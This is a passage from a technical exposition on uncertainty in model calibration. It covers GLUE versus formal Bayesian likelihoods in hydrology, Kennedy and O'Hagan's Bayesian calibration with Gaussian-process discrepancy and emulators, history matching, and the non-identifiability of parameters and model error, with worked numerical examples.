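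Stedinger and colleagues identified a weak point in this defence. The errors in real records are skewed, vary in size with the flow and persist over time, and the traditional informal scores ignore these features just as a simple normal likelihood does. The lack of a good error model is therefore no reason to choose the efficiency in particular. Smith, Beven and Tawn (2008), who support GLUE, concede part of the point in *Informal likelihood measures in model assessment*, where every performance criterion they examined had at least one undesirable property. They add that such criteria may still condition the parameters at least as well as a formal likelihood whose assumptions are mildly wrong.

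Statisticians have since offered a remedy for the narrow formal posterior. Vrugt, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *A Sandwich with Water*, argue that every likelihood in hydrology is misspecified to some degree, so that Bayesian intervals contain the truth less often than they should. They recommend the "sandwich" variance, which econometricians and biostatisticians use widely and hydrologists seldom. For a single parameter and n independent observations it is

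variance of the estimate = B / (nA²)

Here A is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit, and B is the average squared slope of the individual observations' log-likelihoods there. If the model is right, A and B are equal apart from sampling error, and the formula reduces to 1/(nA), the variance of the Bayesian posterior under a weak prior. A and B differ when the model is wrong, and in the paper's hydrological cases the sandwich variance was substantially larger than this posterior variance.

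Raising a likelihood to a power c, as GLUE's exponent does, multiplies A by c and B by c² in the formula, so c cancels and the sandwich variance stays the same. The posterior, however, narrows as c increases. A modeller who picks the exponent by habit therefore sets the posterior's width without using the information about it in the scatter of the data.

The sandwich variance does not solve Beven's problem, because it measures how much the best-fit value would vary between records collected under the same conditions. A gauge that always catches 80% of the rain gives the same wrong θ in every record, so the sandwich interval also narrows around 0.5. Beven, Smith and Freer wrote in 2008 that a reasoned choice between methods was difficult because nobody understood how much information real data contain. Hydrologists have not agreed on one approach since. *A short history of philosophies of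 hydrological model evaluation and hypothesis testing* (Beven, 2025) distinguishes nine philosophies.

### A formal analysis and GLUE on two rivers

Vrugt and colleagues (2008) ran both approaches on the same data from two American rivers, the Leaf River and the French Broad, using HYMOD, a catchment model with five parameters. They used five years of daily flows for calibration and other years for evaluation.

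The formal analysis modeled each day's error as a fraction ρ of the previous day's error plus fresh noise. It also gave each storm its own rainfall multiplier, a factor between 0.25 and 2.5 that corrects the gauge reading. There were 63 parameters to estimate for the Leaf River, which had 57 storms, and 65 for the French Broad, which had 59. Vrugt and colleagues estimated them in two million model runs using DREAM, an adaptive Markov chain sampler like the one that Vrugt and Beven later used for GLUE. For GLUE, Vrugt and colleagues drew 100,000 parameter sets, scored them by the inverse error variance with T = 1 and kept the best 1%.

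The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, that is, the share of observed flows inside them, and their average width in cubic metres per second:

| River and period | DREAM coverage | DREAM width | GLUE coverage | GLUE width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, calibration | 94.2% | 18.2 | 76.9% | 20.6 |
| Leaf River, evaluation | 92.2% | 30.3 | 72.1% | 30.9 |
| French Broad, calibration | 94.8% | 15.9 | 88.4% | 17.1 |
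| French Broad, evaluation | 93.2% | 18.4 | 88.8% | 22.8 |

Vrugt and colleagues concluded that GLUE and DREAM can give very similar estimates of the total uncertainty, and that the two camps have more in common than their debate suggests. Their results support this for the width of the limits but not for the coverage. On the Leaf River, GLUE's 95% limits were slightly wider than DREAM's, yet 28% of the flows in the evaluation period fell outside them, instead of the expected 5%, because the limits were in the wrong places. In one group of storms the gauges had apparently recorded too little rain, and GLUE, which could not correct the rainfall, predicted far too little flow.

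The experiment does not separate the effect of the likelihood from that of the rainfall multipliers and error term, which DREAM had and GLUE lacked. Multipliers for the evaluation years could not be estimated in advance, so Vrugt and colleagues drew them at random from a distribution based on the calibration storms. A GLUE user could add similar random corrections to the rain. GLUE also needed only about a twentieth of the computation, and on the French Broad its average forecast was almost as accurate as DREAM's, with a typical error of 7.86 against 7.83 cubic metres per second in the evaluation period.

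DREAM confined each of the five HYMOD parameters to a small part of its allowed range, while GLUE's behavioural values covered nearly the whole range. Vrugt and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about equifinality from GLUE, which assigns all errors to the parameters.

The estimates of ρ also help determine how much information a daily record contains. For the Leaf River, ρ lay between 0.76 and 0.85. With errors this persistent, n days determine the average error only as well as about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days would. If ρ = 0.8, five years of data contain as much information about the average error as about 200 independent days, so a likelihood that treats all 1,826 days as independent overstates the information about ninefold. GLUE with T = 1 treats the same record as two observations. This understates the information by a much larger factor, unless the record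 also contains errors that last for months or years, as Beven's case requires.

### GLUE as approximate Bayesian computation

Geneticists developed approximate Bayesian computation for models that can simulate data but whose likelihood no one can write down. The user draws a parameter set from the prior, simulates data with it, including random noise, and keeps the parameter set if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. As the tolerance for mismatch shrinks, the parameter sets that are kept approach a sample from the posterior.

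GLUE follows the same steps as approximate Bayesian computation, except that its simulator usually adds no noise. Nott, Marshall and Brown (2012), in *Generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) and approximate Bayesian computation*, showed that GLUE corresponds to an approximate Bayesian procedure even if its score is not a likelihood. The score acts as the kernel, the function that converts the distance between simulated and real data into a weight. Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*, presented approximate Bayesian computation as common ground between GLUE and formal statistical methods.

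The correspondence allows two interpretations of GLUE. GLUE can be an approximation to Bayesian inference for a simulator without error, but this is a weak defence because such a simulator would have to reproduce every flow exactly, and no θ in the river example does. If the score depends only on the differences between simulated and observed flows, GLUE can also be an exact Bayesian analysis of the simulator plus an error whose probability density is proportional to the score.

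Suppose the modeller keeps each value of θ that predicts all four flows to within 0.25, and gives every value kept the same weight. These values lie between 0.483 and 0.525. A Bayesian with a flat prior would get exactly this posterior by assuming that errors are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The modeller has therefore made an assumption about the errors, which a critic can check. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 21% of errors exceed 0.25 in absolute value, so the tolerance is too tight and the narrow range of θ is misleading.

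### Limits of acceptability

In his manifesto on equifinality, Beven proposed extending GLUE with tolerances of this kind, the limits of acceptability. A parameter set is behavioural only if its predictions stay within the limits around every observation. The width of the limits should come from what is known about the errors in the measured flows and the rain, whereas a threshold on the efficiency has no connection with the quality of the data. Limits also avoid one form of incoherence, because the order and grouping of the observations make no difference when a parameter set has to pass every test.

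Such a test can reject every candidate, which a ranking by score never does. In the river example, limits of 20% above and below each observed flow leave no acceptable θ, because θ must be at least 0.56 to pass for the first storm and at most 0.48 to pass for the second. The best values pass for three of the four storms, while the least-squares value of 0.5 passes for only two.

In their 2014 repetition of the Gwy study, Beven and Binley required simulated flows to stay within ±20% of the observed flows, and all 500,000 runs failed. The best run met the limits at 82% of the time steps in the first storm. The failure may come from errors in the rainfall data rather than from the model's equations, because the runs test both together.

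Limits that are too tight reject good models, a type II error in this setting. If θ = 0.5 were exactly right and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, that model would pass the ±20% test at all four storms only about 22% of the time. The requirement is harder to meet over a long record. A model with a 99% probability of meeting its limits at each step would meet them at all 300 of 300 independent steps only about 5% of the time.

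For this reason, modellers often relax the test. Teweldebrhan, Burkhart and Schuler (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty analysis for an operational hydrological model*, studied the Nea catchment in Norway with a model built for hydropower forecasts. They had no measured relation between water level and flow to estimate the error in the flow data, so they assumed 25%. No parameter set kept the simulated flow within these error limits at every time step, even after they widened the limits as far as seemed physically reasonable. They then kept the original limits and lowered the share of time steps at which a run had to meet them. The ensemble's results were comparable to those of GLUE with an ordinary score. This is practical, but the required share is a new threshold, and choosing it after seeing the runs fail weakens the test.

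Researchers have recently looked for better ways to justify the limits. Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, based theirs on the uncertainty of event runoff coefficients, the share of a storm's rain that reaches the river (θ in the example). All 100,000 parameter sets failed. The paper also applies the limits to time steps ranked by flow and allows for timing errors, so a flood simulated slightly too early need not count as a failure. Gupta, Hantush and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of hydrological models at gauged and ungauged basins*, set the limits using machine learning. Their stated aim was to avoid rejecting good models because of errors in the data.

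Another approach is to test the runs against more than one kind of measurement, but this does not always narrow the predictions. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (2026) found, as their title states, that *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality*. This can happen when the equations are wrong. If no parameter set can match both the river flow and the soil moisture, the sets with the best combined score fit the flow less well, and their predicted flows can vary more than those of sets chosen for their fit to the flow alone.

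## Calibrating a computer model with Bayesian statistics

GLUE attributes every misfit to the parameters, including misfits caused by errors in the equations. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, Bayesian calibration, adds a separate term for the simulator's systematic error, which the modeller estimates together with the parameters from the same observations.

### The equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan start from this equation:

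observation = ρ × simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The inputs x are conditions that someone can measure or set in each case, such as the rain in a storm. The parameters θ are unknown and keep the same values for the whole application. Kennedy and O'Hagan give the example of a model of a new drug in the body, where x includes the size and frequency of the tablets and θ includes the rates at which the drug moves between parts of the body.

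*Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* (Loeppky, Bingham and Welch, 2006) distinguishes calibration, where θ is a real physical quantity such as the rate of a chemical reaction, from tuning, where θ is only a setting that brings the simulator closer to reality. The mathematics is the same for both.

The factor ρ corrects a simulator whose output has the right pattern but varies too much or too little. It does not help in the river example, because the simulator is θx and the data determine only the product ρθ. Loeppky and colleagues also found it unimportant in their applications. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, set ρ to 1, as most later papers do. The river equation then becomes y = θx + δ(x) + noise.

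The discrepancy δ(x), which Kennedy and O'Hagan call "model inadequacy", is the difference between reality and the simulator run at its best parameter values. It depends on x because a simulator can be accurate for light rain and wrong for heavy rain. It also absorbs any systematic error in the measured flows, because the data aren't enough to tell whether the gauge or the simulator is biased. The noise has mean zero and is independent between observations.

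Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish six kinds of uncertainty in the use of a simulator:

| Kind | Example for the river | Where the method accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | The true share θ is unknown | Posterior distribution of θ |
| Model inadequacy | Flow rises faster than rainfall | Discrepancy δ(x) |
| Residual variability | Two equal storms produce different flows | Noise |
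| Observation error | Someone misreads the flow | Noise |
| Parametric variability | The rain in the next storm is unknown | Averaging the predictions over x |
| Code uncertainty | Nobody has run the simulator at these inputs | Emulator, a statistical stand-in for the simulator |

Observation error and residual variability share a term because the data seldom allow a modeller to separate them.

### Gaussian processes

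The discrepancy has a value at every x, so a prior for it has to be a probability distribution over whole functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, under which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. To specify one, the modeller chooses a mean function, which gives the expected value at each x, and a covariance function, which gives the covariance between the values at any two points x and x′. The mean is often a constant. A common covariance function is

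σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the function's value at any one point. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two points can be before their values become nearly unrelated.

Suppose that a function has mean 0 and σ = 1, and that its value at x = 0 turns out to be 1. The table gives the expected value at other points, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Distance from the known point | Length scale 0.5 | Length scale 2 |
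|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.97 (0.25) |
| 1 | 0.14 (0.99) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| 2 | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.61 (0.80) |

A known value constrains the function one unit away considerably when the length scale is 2, but hardly at all when it is 0.5. A shorter length scale therefore describes a function that changes more quickly.

The calculation is similar for several noisy observations. Let r be the list of differences between the observations and the mean, K the table (matrix) of covariances between the observed points, k the list of covariances between the new point and the observed ones, and s² the noise variance. With I for the identity matrix,

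expected value = mean + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹r

variance = σ² − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

The expected value is the mean plus a weighted sum of the observed differences, in which nearby points usually count most. Far from all the data, k shrinks to zero, and the prediction returns to the mean with the full standard deviation σ. If σ, ℓ and s stay fixed, the variance depends on where the observations lie but not on their values, so surprisingly large errors don't change the stated uncertainty.

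### Emulators for slow simulators

The formal analysis of the Leaf River took two million model runs. If each run took an hour, one computer would need about 228 years. For slow simulators, Kennedy and O'Hagan fit a second Gaussian process to a limited number of runs and use it as an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator.

An emulator gives a probability distribution for the simulator's output at untried inputs. According to O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, it has to return the known output with no uncertainty at inputs where the simulator has been run, and interpolate plausibly with a realistic spread everywhere else. O'Hagan's example is a wavy curve of one input. After two runs, the emulator's mean is a straight line and the uncertainty between the runs is large. After five runs, almost no uncertainty remains between them, but it grows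 quickly outside their range. In O'Hagan's experience at the time, neural networks usually failed the second requirement because they allowed for too little uncertainty.

The modeller chooses the runs to cover the space of x and θ together, often with the Latin hypercube sampling that Blasone and colleagues used for GLUE. Loeppky and colleagues emulated a simple model of a chemical reaction with 21 such runs, which covered time (x) and an unknown decay rate (θ). They also studied a simulator of spot welding, in which an electric current fuses two metal sheets. The simulator had one unknown parameter, related to the heat generated where the sheets touch, and they combined 47 simulator runs with data from 120 welds.

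The number of runs does not have to grow rapidly as inputs are added, because O'Hagan points out that most simulators respond strongly to only a few of their inputs. The emulator has a separate length scale for each input, and a very long one means that the input hardly matters. Two hundred runs are sparse in 25 dimensions, but if only five of the inputs matter, the runs cover the space of those five fairly densely.

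This efficiency relies on the simulator's output varying smoothly with its inputs. Many environmental models break that assumption because they switch equations at a threshold, for instance when the soil becomes saturated. To test the emulator, modellers can run the simulator at new inputs and check whether the results fall within the emulator's intervals as often as they should.

### Priors and the posterior

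The modeller next sets a prior for θ. Without expert knowledge, the modeller can use a uniform prior over a finite range. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter on the method, recommends a prior that mildly favours the middle of the range, because the posterior can otherwise concentrate at the edges.

The means, standard deviations and length scales of the Gaussian processes are also unknown. Kennedy and O'Hagan give the constant means a flat prior and average over them. They estimate the emulator's covariance function from the simulator runs, then estimate ρ, the noise variance and the discrepancy's covariance function from the observations, and hold all these estimates fixed from then on. This saves a great deal of computing, but it leaves out the uncertainty about the fixed values, although their stated aim was to allow for all sources of uncertainty.

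For a fast simulator, the likelihood of θ follows directly from the equation, because the differences between the observations and the simulator's output at θ have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix K + s²I. For a slow simulator, the runs and the observations together follow one larger normal distribution, and the emulator supplies the covariances between them.

Most users then sample the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chain accepts a proposed move with a probability that depends on how much the move raises or lowers the posterior, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* uses this approach for a particle accelerator and for spot welding. Kennedy and O'Hagan had few parameters and expected such sampling to be difficult, so they integrated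 over θ numerically. Sung and Tuo list two R packages for the Bayesian calculation, BACCO and CaliCo.

### Combining the parts in a prediction

The river simulator is fast, so the example needs a Gaussian process only for the discrepancy. Suppose the modeller gives it mean 0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a length scale of 2, and keeps the noise at 0.2 and the flat prior for θ. The posterior mean of θ is then 0.49 and its standard deviation 0.067, compared with 0.50 and 0.037 without a discrepancy. The standard deviation is larger because the discrepancy can account for part of the misfit, so a wider range of θ values is consistent with the data.

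For each θ, the prediction is the simulator's output plus the discrepancy that the four observations suggest. At x = 5 this gives:

| θ | Simulator output | Expected discrepancy | Predicted average flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | +0.18 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.02 | 2.48 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.21 | 2.79 |

The correction pulls the three predictions towards each other. The simulator outputs for θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 differ by 1.0, but the corrected predictions differ by only 0.61. Because the correction partly offsets a change in θ, it is hard to separate θ from the discrepancy using the data, even when the data determine the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy fairly well.

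Averaging over the posterior of θ gives a prediction of 2.45 for the next flow. Its variance has three parts: 0.040 from the noise, 0.042 from the uncertainty about θ, and 0.023 from the remaining uncertainty about the discrepancy given θ. They add up to 0.105, so the standard deviation is 0.32 and the 95% interval is 1.82 to 3.09. Without the discrepancy, the interval was 1.97 to 3.03.

The wider interval still depends on the values chosen for the discrepancy term. With a very short length scale, the error in one storm would give no information about the error in the next, and the interval would widen to between 1.75 and 3.25. Four observations are too few to choose between the two length scales. At x = 10, far beyond the data, the correction would be almost zero, and the calculation would allow for a typical discrepancy of only 0.2. This is far too small if the true relation bends upwards.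 The discrepancy term protects against errors of the size and smoothness that the modeller has assumed, and predictions depend most on this assumption when they extrapolate.

### The accident at Tomsk

Kennedy and O'Hagan tested their method on data from a 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, which left radioactive ruthenium-106 on the surrounding land. An aerial survey supplied 695 measurements of the deposit. The simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a simple formula for how a cloud drifts downwind, spreads sideways and loses material to the ground. The model runs so quickly that they did not need an emulator.

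The inputs x were the distance downwind and the distance from the plume's centre line. The two unknown parameters were the logarithms of the amount of material released and of its settling speed. Kennedy and O'Hagan centred their normal priors on values from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board and set the variances to 5. These priors are vague, since one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about nine in the amount released or the settling speed.

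They calibrated with 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the measurements and predicted the logarithm of the deposit at 670 others. They compared three strategies: interpolating the measurements with a Gaussian process and no simulator, using the plume model with its best-fitting parameters and no correction, and Bayesian calibration. The table gives the root mean square errors:

| Strategy | 10 measurements | 25 measurements |
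|---|---|---|
| Interpolation alone | 0.75 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Best-fitting plume model | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Bayesian calibration | about 0.4 | 0.36 |

An error of 0.82 in the logarithm means the prediction is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, and an error of 0.36 corresponds to a factor of 1.4. Bayesian calibration with ten measurements was more accurate than either interpolation or the plume model alone with 25. Interpolation cannot reproduce the shape of a plume from so few points, and the plume model alone cannot represent the real deposit's departures from the ideal shape.

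*Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use During Accident Response (SECTAR)*, a British report on work with O'Hagan's group, reports that the observed plume was wider than the simulated one even after the parameters were adjusted. Otherwise the pattern was about as close to a textbook plume as real measurements get. This left little room for a statistical correction to improve the predictions, which makes the gain more impressive. However, all the test points came from the same survey, so the experiment measures how well the method fills in a map from a few readings. It gives no evidence about land beyond the surveyed area or about a different accident.

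The stated uncertainties were less successful than the predictions. Kennedy and O'Hagan divided each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation, which should produce a standard normal distribution. With 25 measurements, Bayesian calibration came closer to this than interpolation did, but the errors from both methods had heavy tails. Some measurements were several standard deviations from the prediction, which would be very unlikely under a normal distribution.

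Researchers still use Bayesian calibration for plume models. In *Bayesian estimation of model parameters in a Gaussian plume model*, Frankemölle, Camps and colleagues (2025) use gamma radiation measured close to the source. They split each reading into natural background and the plume's contribution, and handle both in a single Bayesian framework. They call estimating the source "very much an open topic". Sung and Tuo also list applications in climate science, epidemiology, nuclear physics and digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines or other systems that receive data from the originals.

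### Joint and modular fitting

A joint analysis estimates everything, including the emulator, from the runs and the observations together. This is the standard Bayesian calculation and makes the most efficient use of the available information, which matters when the simulator is so slow that only a few runs exist. Kennedy and O'Hagan already departed from it slightly by estimating the emulator's covariance function from the runs alone.

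Modular fitting goes further and separates the stages completely. Liu, Bayarri and Berger proposed it under this name in 2009. *Calibration and Sensitivity* sets out a simple version:

1. Fit the emulator to the simulator runs only.
2. For each candidate θ, subtract the emulator's predictions from the observations and fit the discrepancy to what is left.
3. Choose the θ with the highest product of likelihood and prior, or sample θ from its posterior.
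4. If step 3 produced a single best value, repeat the fit on resampled data to see how much it varies.

Many practitioners prefer to fit the emulator separately because joint fitting can distort it. The emulator should reproduce the simulator, and its training data are exact. In a joint fit, the observations can pull it away from the simulator's real output if that improves the overall fit. Liu and colleagues found this in a simple test case. A poor emulator, a θ far from the best value and a large discrepancy can then compensate for each other, and this cannot be seen in the final prediction. The Markov chain also tends to move slowly among such combinations.

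The other reason for a modular fit is that it takes less computation. The number of operations needed to handle a covariance matrix grows with the cube of its size. With 1,000 runs and 100 observations, a direct joint calculation handles a matrix with 1,100 rows at every step of the chain, which takes about 1.3 billion operations per step. A modular fit handles the large matrix once, and each later step needs a matrix with only 100 rows, which takes about a million operations.

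Monari (2017), in *A quasi-Bayesian framework for the development of computer models*, applied this kind of fitting to energy models of a test building. He notes that such models can have close to 100 parameters. He first fixed the emulator at its best-fitting values and then estimated the physical parameters. He built the discrepancy so that it could represent only patterns the simulator could not produce.

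Modular fitting does not use the observations to improve the emulator. It can also leave out the code uncertainty, as in a version Sung and Tuo describe, where the emulator's average prediction replaces the simulator as if it were exact. This loses little when there are many simulator runs, but when there are few, the modeller should also carry the emulator's variance into the second stage, which takes little extra work.

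### History matching

History matching answers a more modest question than calibration: which values of θ are too far from the data to be worth keeping? For each θ the modeller computes an implausibility,

I(θ) = (y − E[f(θ)])ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − E[f(θ)])

Here y is the list of observations and E[f(θ)] is the emulator's expected output for them. V is the covariance matrix of their difference, which includes the noise, the discrepancy and the emulator's uncertainty. The modeller discards every θ whose implausibility exceeds a threshold, runs the simulator again in the remaining region, improves the emulator there and repeats the test.

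With the same discrepancy and noise as before, the five values of θ that served for GLUE have these implausibilities:

| θ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(θ) | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 13.0 |

If the assumed variances are right, the true θ gives a value above 9.49 only 5% of the time. This threshold rules out θ = 0.3 and 0.7 and keeps the three values that GLUE kept with an efficiency above 0.5. As with GLUE's limits of acceptability, the modeller sets the tolerance from what they know about the errors, here stated as a variance for each source.

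History matching can reject every θ, whereas a posterior distribution always adds up to one, however badly every θ fits. History matching therefore works well as a preliminary test. It assigns no probabilities to the values it keeps, so a modeller who needs a predictive distribution can then calibrate within the remaining region.

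## Telling a model's parameters apart from its errors

Bayesian calibration often cannot separate θ from the discrepancy. The problem is easiest to see with the simplest possible discrepancy for the river, bx, where b has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1:

y = θx + bx + noise = (θ + b)x + noise

The four storms constrain only the sum θ + b. With a flat prior on θ, this sum has the same posterior that θ had before, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.037. The error b keeps its prior distribution, because an opposite change in θ can cancel any change in b. Since θ is the sum minus b, the two variances add to 0.0365² + 0.1² = 0.0113, and the standard deviation of θ rises from 0.037 to 0.106. A hundred similar storms would reduce the standard deviation of θ + b to 0.007, but that of θ would stay above 0.1 however many storms were added.

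The prediction at x = 5 and its interval do not change, because they depend only on the sum. A modeller who only wants to forecast this river with this gauge can therefore ignore the problem.

Telling θ apart from b matters when someone uses θ without b. For the gauge that catches 80% of the rain, the true θ is 0.4 and b is 0.1. Once a technician replaces it with an accurate gauge, b no longer applies, and the average flow at x = 5 is 5θ = 2.0. Calibration without a discrepancy gives a 95% interval of 2.14 to 2.86 for this flow, which excludes the true value. Calibration with a discrepancy gives 1.46 to 3.54, which contains the true value but is about three times as wide.

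### Why more data do not help

The same problem arises with any simulator. Let r(x) be reality and f(x, θ) the simulator's output. For every θ, the discrepancy

δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ)

makes simulator and discrepancy together match reality perfectly. Wong, Storlie and Lee (2014), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, point out that two different values of θ, each with its own discrepancy, give the observations the same distribution, so no data can tell them apart. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. It is a form of equifinality that the discrepancy term itself creates.

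Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, because the priors favour some combinations over others. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) concludes that the prior must constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy well. In the river example, a modeller can constrain θ with the normal prior from the first section, which has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.05. The posterior then has mean 0.42 and standard deviation 0.045, so the data have added little. The modeller may instead know that a gauge can lose rain but never add any, which rules out negative values of b. With the flat prior on θ, the posterior then also has mean 0.42, with standard deviation 0.07. In both cases the shift from 0.5 towards the true 0.4 comes from the prior.

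Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, measured how much a flexible discrepancy can reduce the information that data give about a parameter. Their simulator has a constant output θ, and the true value is 0. They drew 200 observations from a Gaussian process whose length scale equals the whole range of x, and compared the log-likelihoods of θ = 0 and θ = 1. The average difference was 0.93, so the data were only about 2.5 times as probable under the true value as under the false one. Two independent observations would separate the two values about as well, and 200 independent observations would give an average difference of 100.

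### The simple machine

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) tests what calibration can recover when the truth is known. Its example is an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y, and *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives figures for it. The simulator is θx, as for the river, and θ is the machine's efficiency without friction, whose true value is 0.65. Friction grows with effort, so the real output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At x = 4 the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would do without friction.

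The table shows the estimates of θ from a calibration without a discrepancy term, with standard deviations in brackets. The observations are evenly spread over three ranges of effort.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
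| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and 6.6 with 91. As with the faulty gauge, the posterior narrows around a wrong value. O'Hagan reports the same for a simulator of an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. After calibration with 91 observations from the early warming, the simulator predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the true peak was 12.2.

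Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy with the usual vague prior, a Gaussian process with mean zero. The posterior of θ became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value, 0.65. Predictions at x = 1.5, inside the data's range of 0 to 4, were correct and improved with more observations. At x = 6, outside that range, the prediction was acceptable but did not improve with more observations. Predictions deteriorated at larger x, where the forecast reverts to the simulator's output.

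They recovered the true efficiency only after building knowledge about friction into the prior. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. An engineer could state these facts before seeing any data, since a machine at rest loses nothing and losses grow with effort. O'Hagan warns that extrapolation needs even better knowledge, because the modeller must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no observations.

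Knowing the true θ is not enough to extrapolate well. At x = 6 the machine's formula gives a real output of 3.0. The biased estimate of 0.565 from the middle column predicts 3.39, while the true efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.9, which is further off. The true value gives a better forecast only if the modeller also has a good estimate of the friction at x = 6.

### The value that the calibration converges to

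The vague prior does more than widen the posterior. It also determines which θ the calibration favours, and Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, recall their proof from the previous year that this value can be unreasonable. In the noise-free case with a fixed covariance function, the most likely θ is the one that minimises

δᵀK⁻¹δ

where δ is the list of gaps between the observations and the simulator's output, and K is their covariance matrix under the prior. Overstall and McGree (2022), in *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*, stress that the dependence on the chosen covariance function does not fade as observations accumulate.

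An example with only two inputs makes the effect visible. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, takes the simulator θ/4 + 2x + sin(θx), with true outputs of 2.3 at x = 1 and 3.9 at x = 2. No θ reproduces both. If the prior gives the two gaps a correlation of 0.75, the quantity to minimise is proportional to δ₁² − 1.5δ₁δ₂ + δ₂². The table compares the θ that minimises it with the θ that minimises the ordinary sum of squares:

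| θ | Gap at x = 1 | Gap at x = 2 | Sum of squares | Penalty under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.108 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.022 | 0.27 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Under the prior, neighbouring gaps are likely to have the same sign. Bayesian calibration therefore favours θ = −0.108, although the sum of squared gaps is twice as large there. With many inputs, it can likewise favour a simulator that is far from the data everywhere, as long as the gap is smooth.

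Tuo and Wu's later result is more reassuring, because the predictions converge to the truth even when θ does not. With noise-free data, the predicted discrepancy at an observed point equals the gap exactly, so the prediction there equals the observation whatever θ is. As the observations fill the range, the possible error between them shrinks. Tuo and Wu also derive a rate of convergence for noisy data. Their proofs cover fast simulators and one common family of covariance functions, and apply only inside the region where the observations lie. The result agrees with the simple machine example, where a vague discrepancy was enough for interpolation.

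### Defining θ as the best fit

One remedy is to define θ so that the data can determine it. In L2 calibration, which Tuo and Wu proposed in 2015, the target is the value that minimises the integrated squared gap between reality and the simulator:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ (r(x) − f(x, θ))² dx

Reality is unknown, so the modeller first fits a smooth curve to the observations and then looks for the θ that brings the simulator closest to this curve. Ordinary least squares on the observations converges to the same value if the inputs are spread evenly, but is generally less precise unless the simulator is exact. Wong and colleagues use this simpler method to estimate θ, then fit a smooth curve to the residuals to estimate the discrepancy. They repeat both steps on resampled data to get intervals for θ, the discrepancy and the predictions.

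Under L2 calibration, θ loses its physical meaning. In the last row of the simple-machine table, the L2 value for the efficiency of the same machine is 0.605, 0.565 or 0.529, depending on which of the three ranges is used. Plumlee gives another example, in which a ball is thrown downwards at a speed of 1 with gravity set to 10, and the simulator ignores air resistance. During the first unit of time, the simulator reproduces the ball's path better with a speed of 1.5 and a gravity of 6 than with the true values. That is what a modeller wants from a tuning parameter, but it would badly mislead a physicist who wanted to measure gravity.

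Gu and Wang add that the basic method gives a single value of θ with no uncertainty, and has no model of the discrepancy that could improve its predictions. The two-step method of Wong and colleagues estimates the uncertainty and models the discrepancy. Overstall and McGree describe a Bayesian method by Xie and Xu that also estimates the uncertainty in θ. It puts a Gaussian process prior on the real process. Each possible curve for that process has a best-fitting θ, so the posterior distribution over curves gives a distribution for the best-fitting θ.

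### Restricting the discrepancy

Plumlee keeps Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation but changes the prior for the discrepancy. If θ minimises the integrated squared gap, the derivative of that integral with respect to θ must be zero, which means that

∫ (∂f/∂θ) δ(x) dx = 0

The discrepancy must be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient. In other words, it may not contain any pattern that a small change in θ could produce. The ordinary Gaussian process allows discrepancies that break this rule, and Plumlee shows that this makes the posterior of θ broader than it needs to be. He replaces the covariance function c(x, x′) with

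c(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x′)

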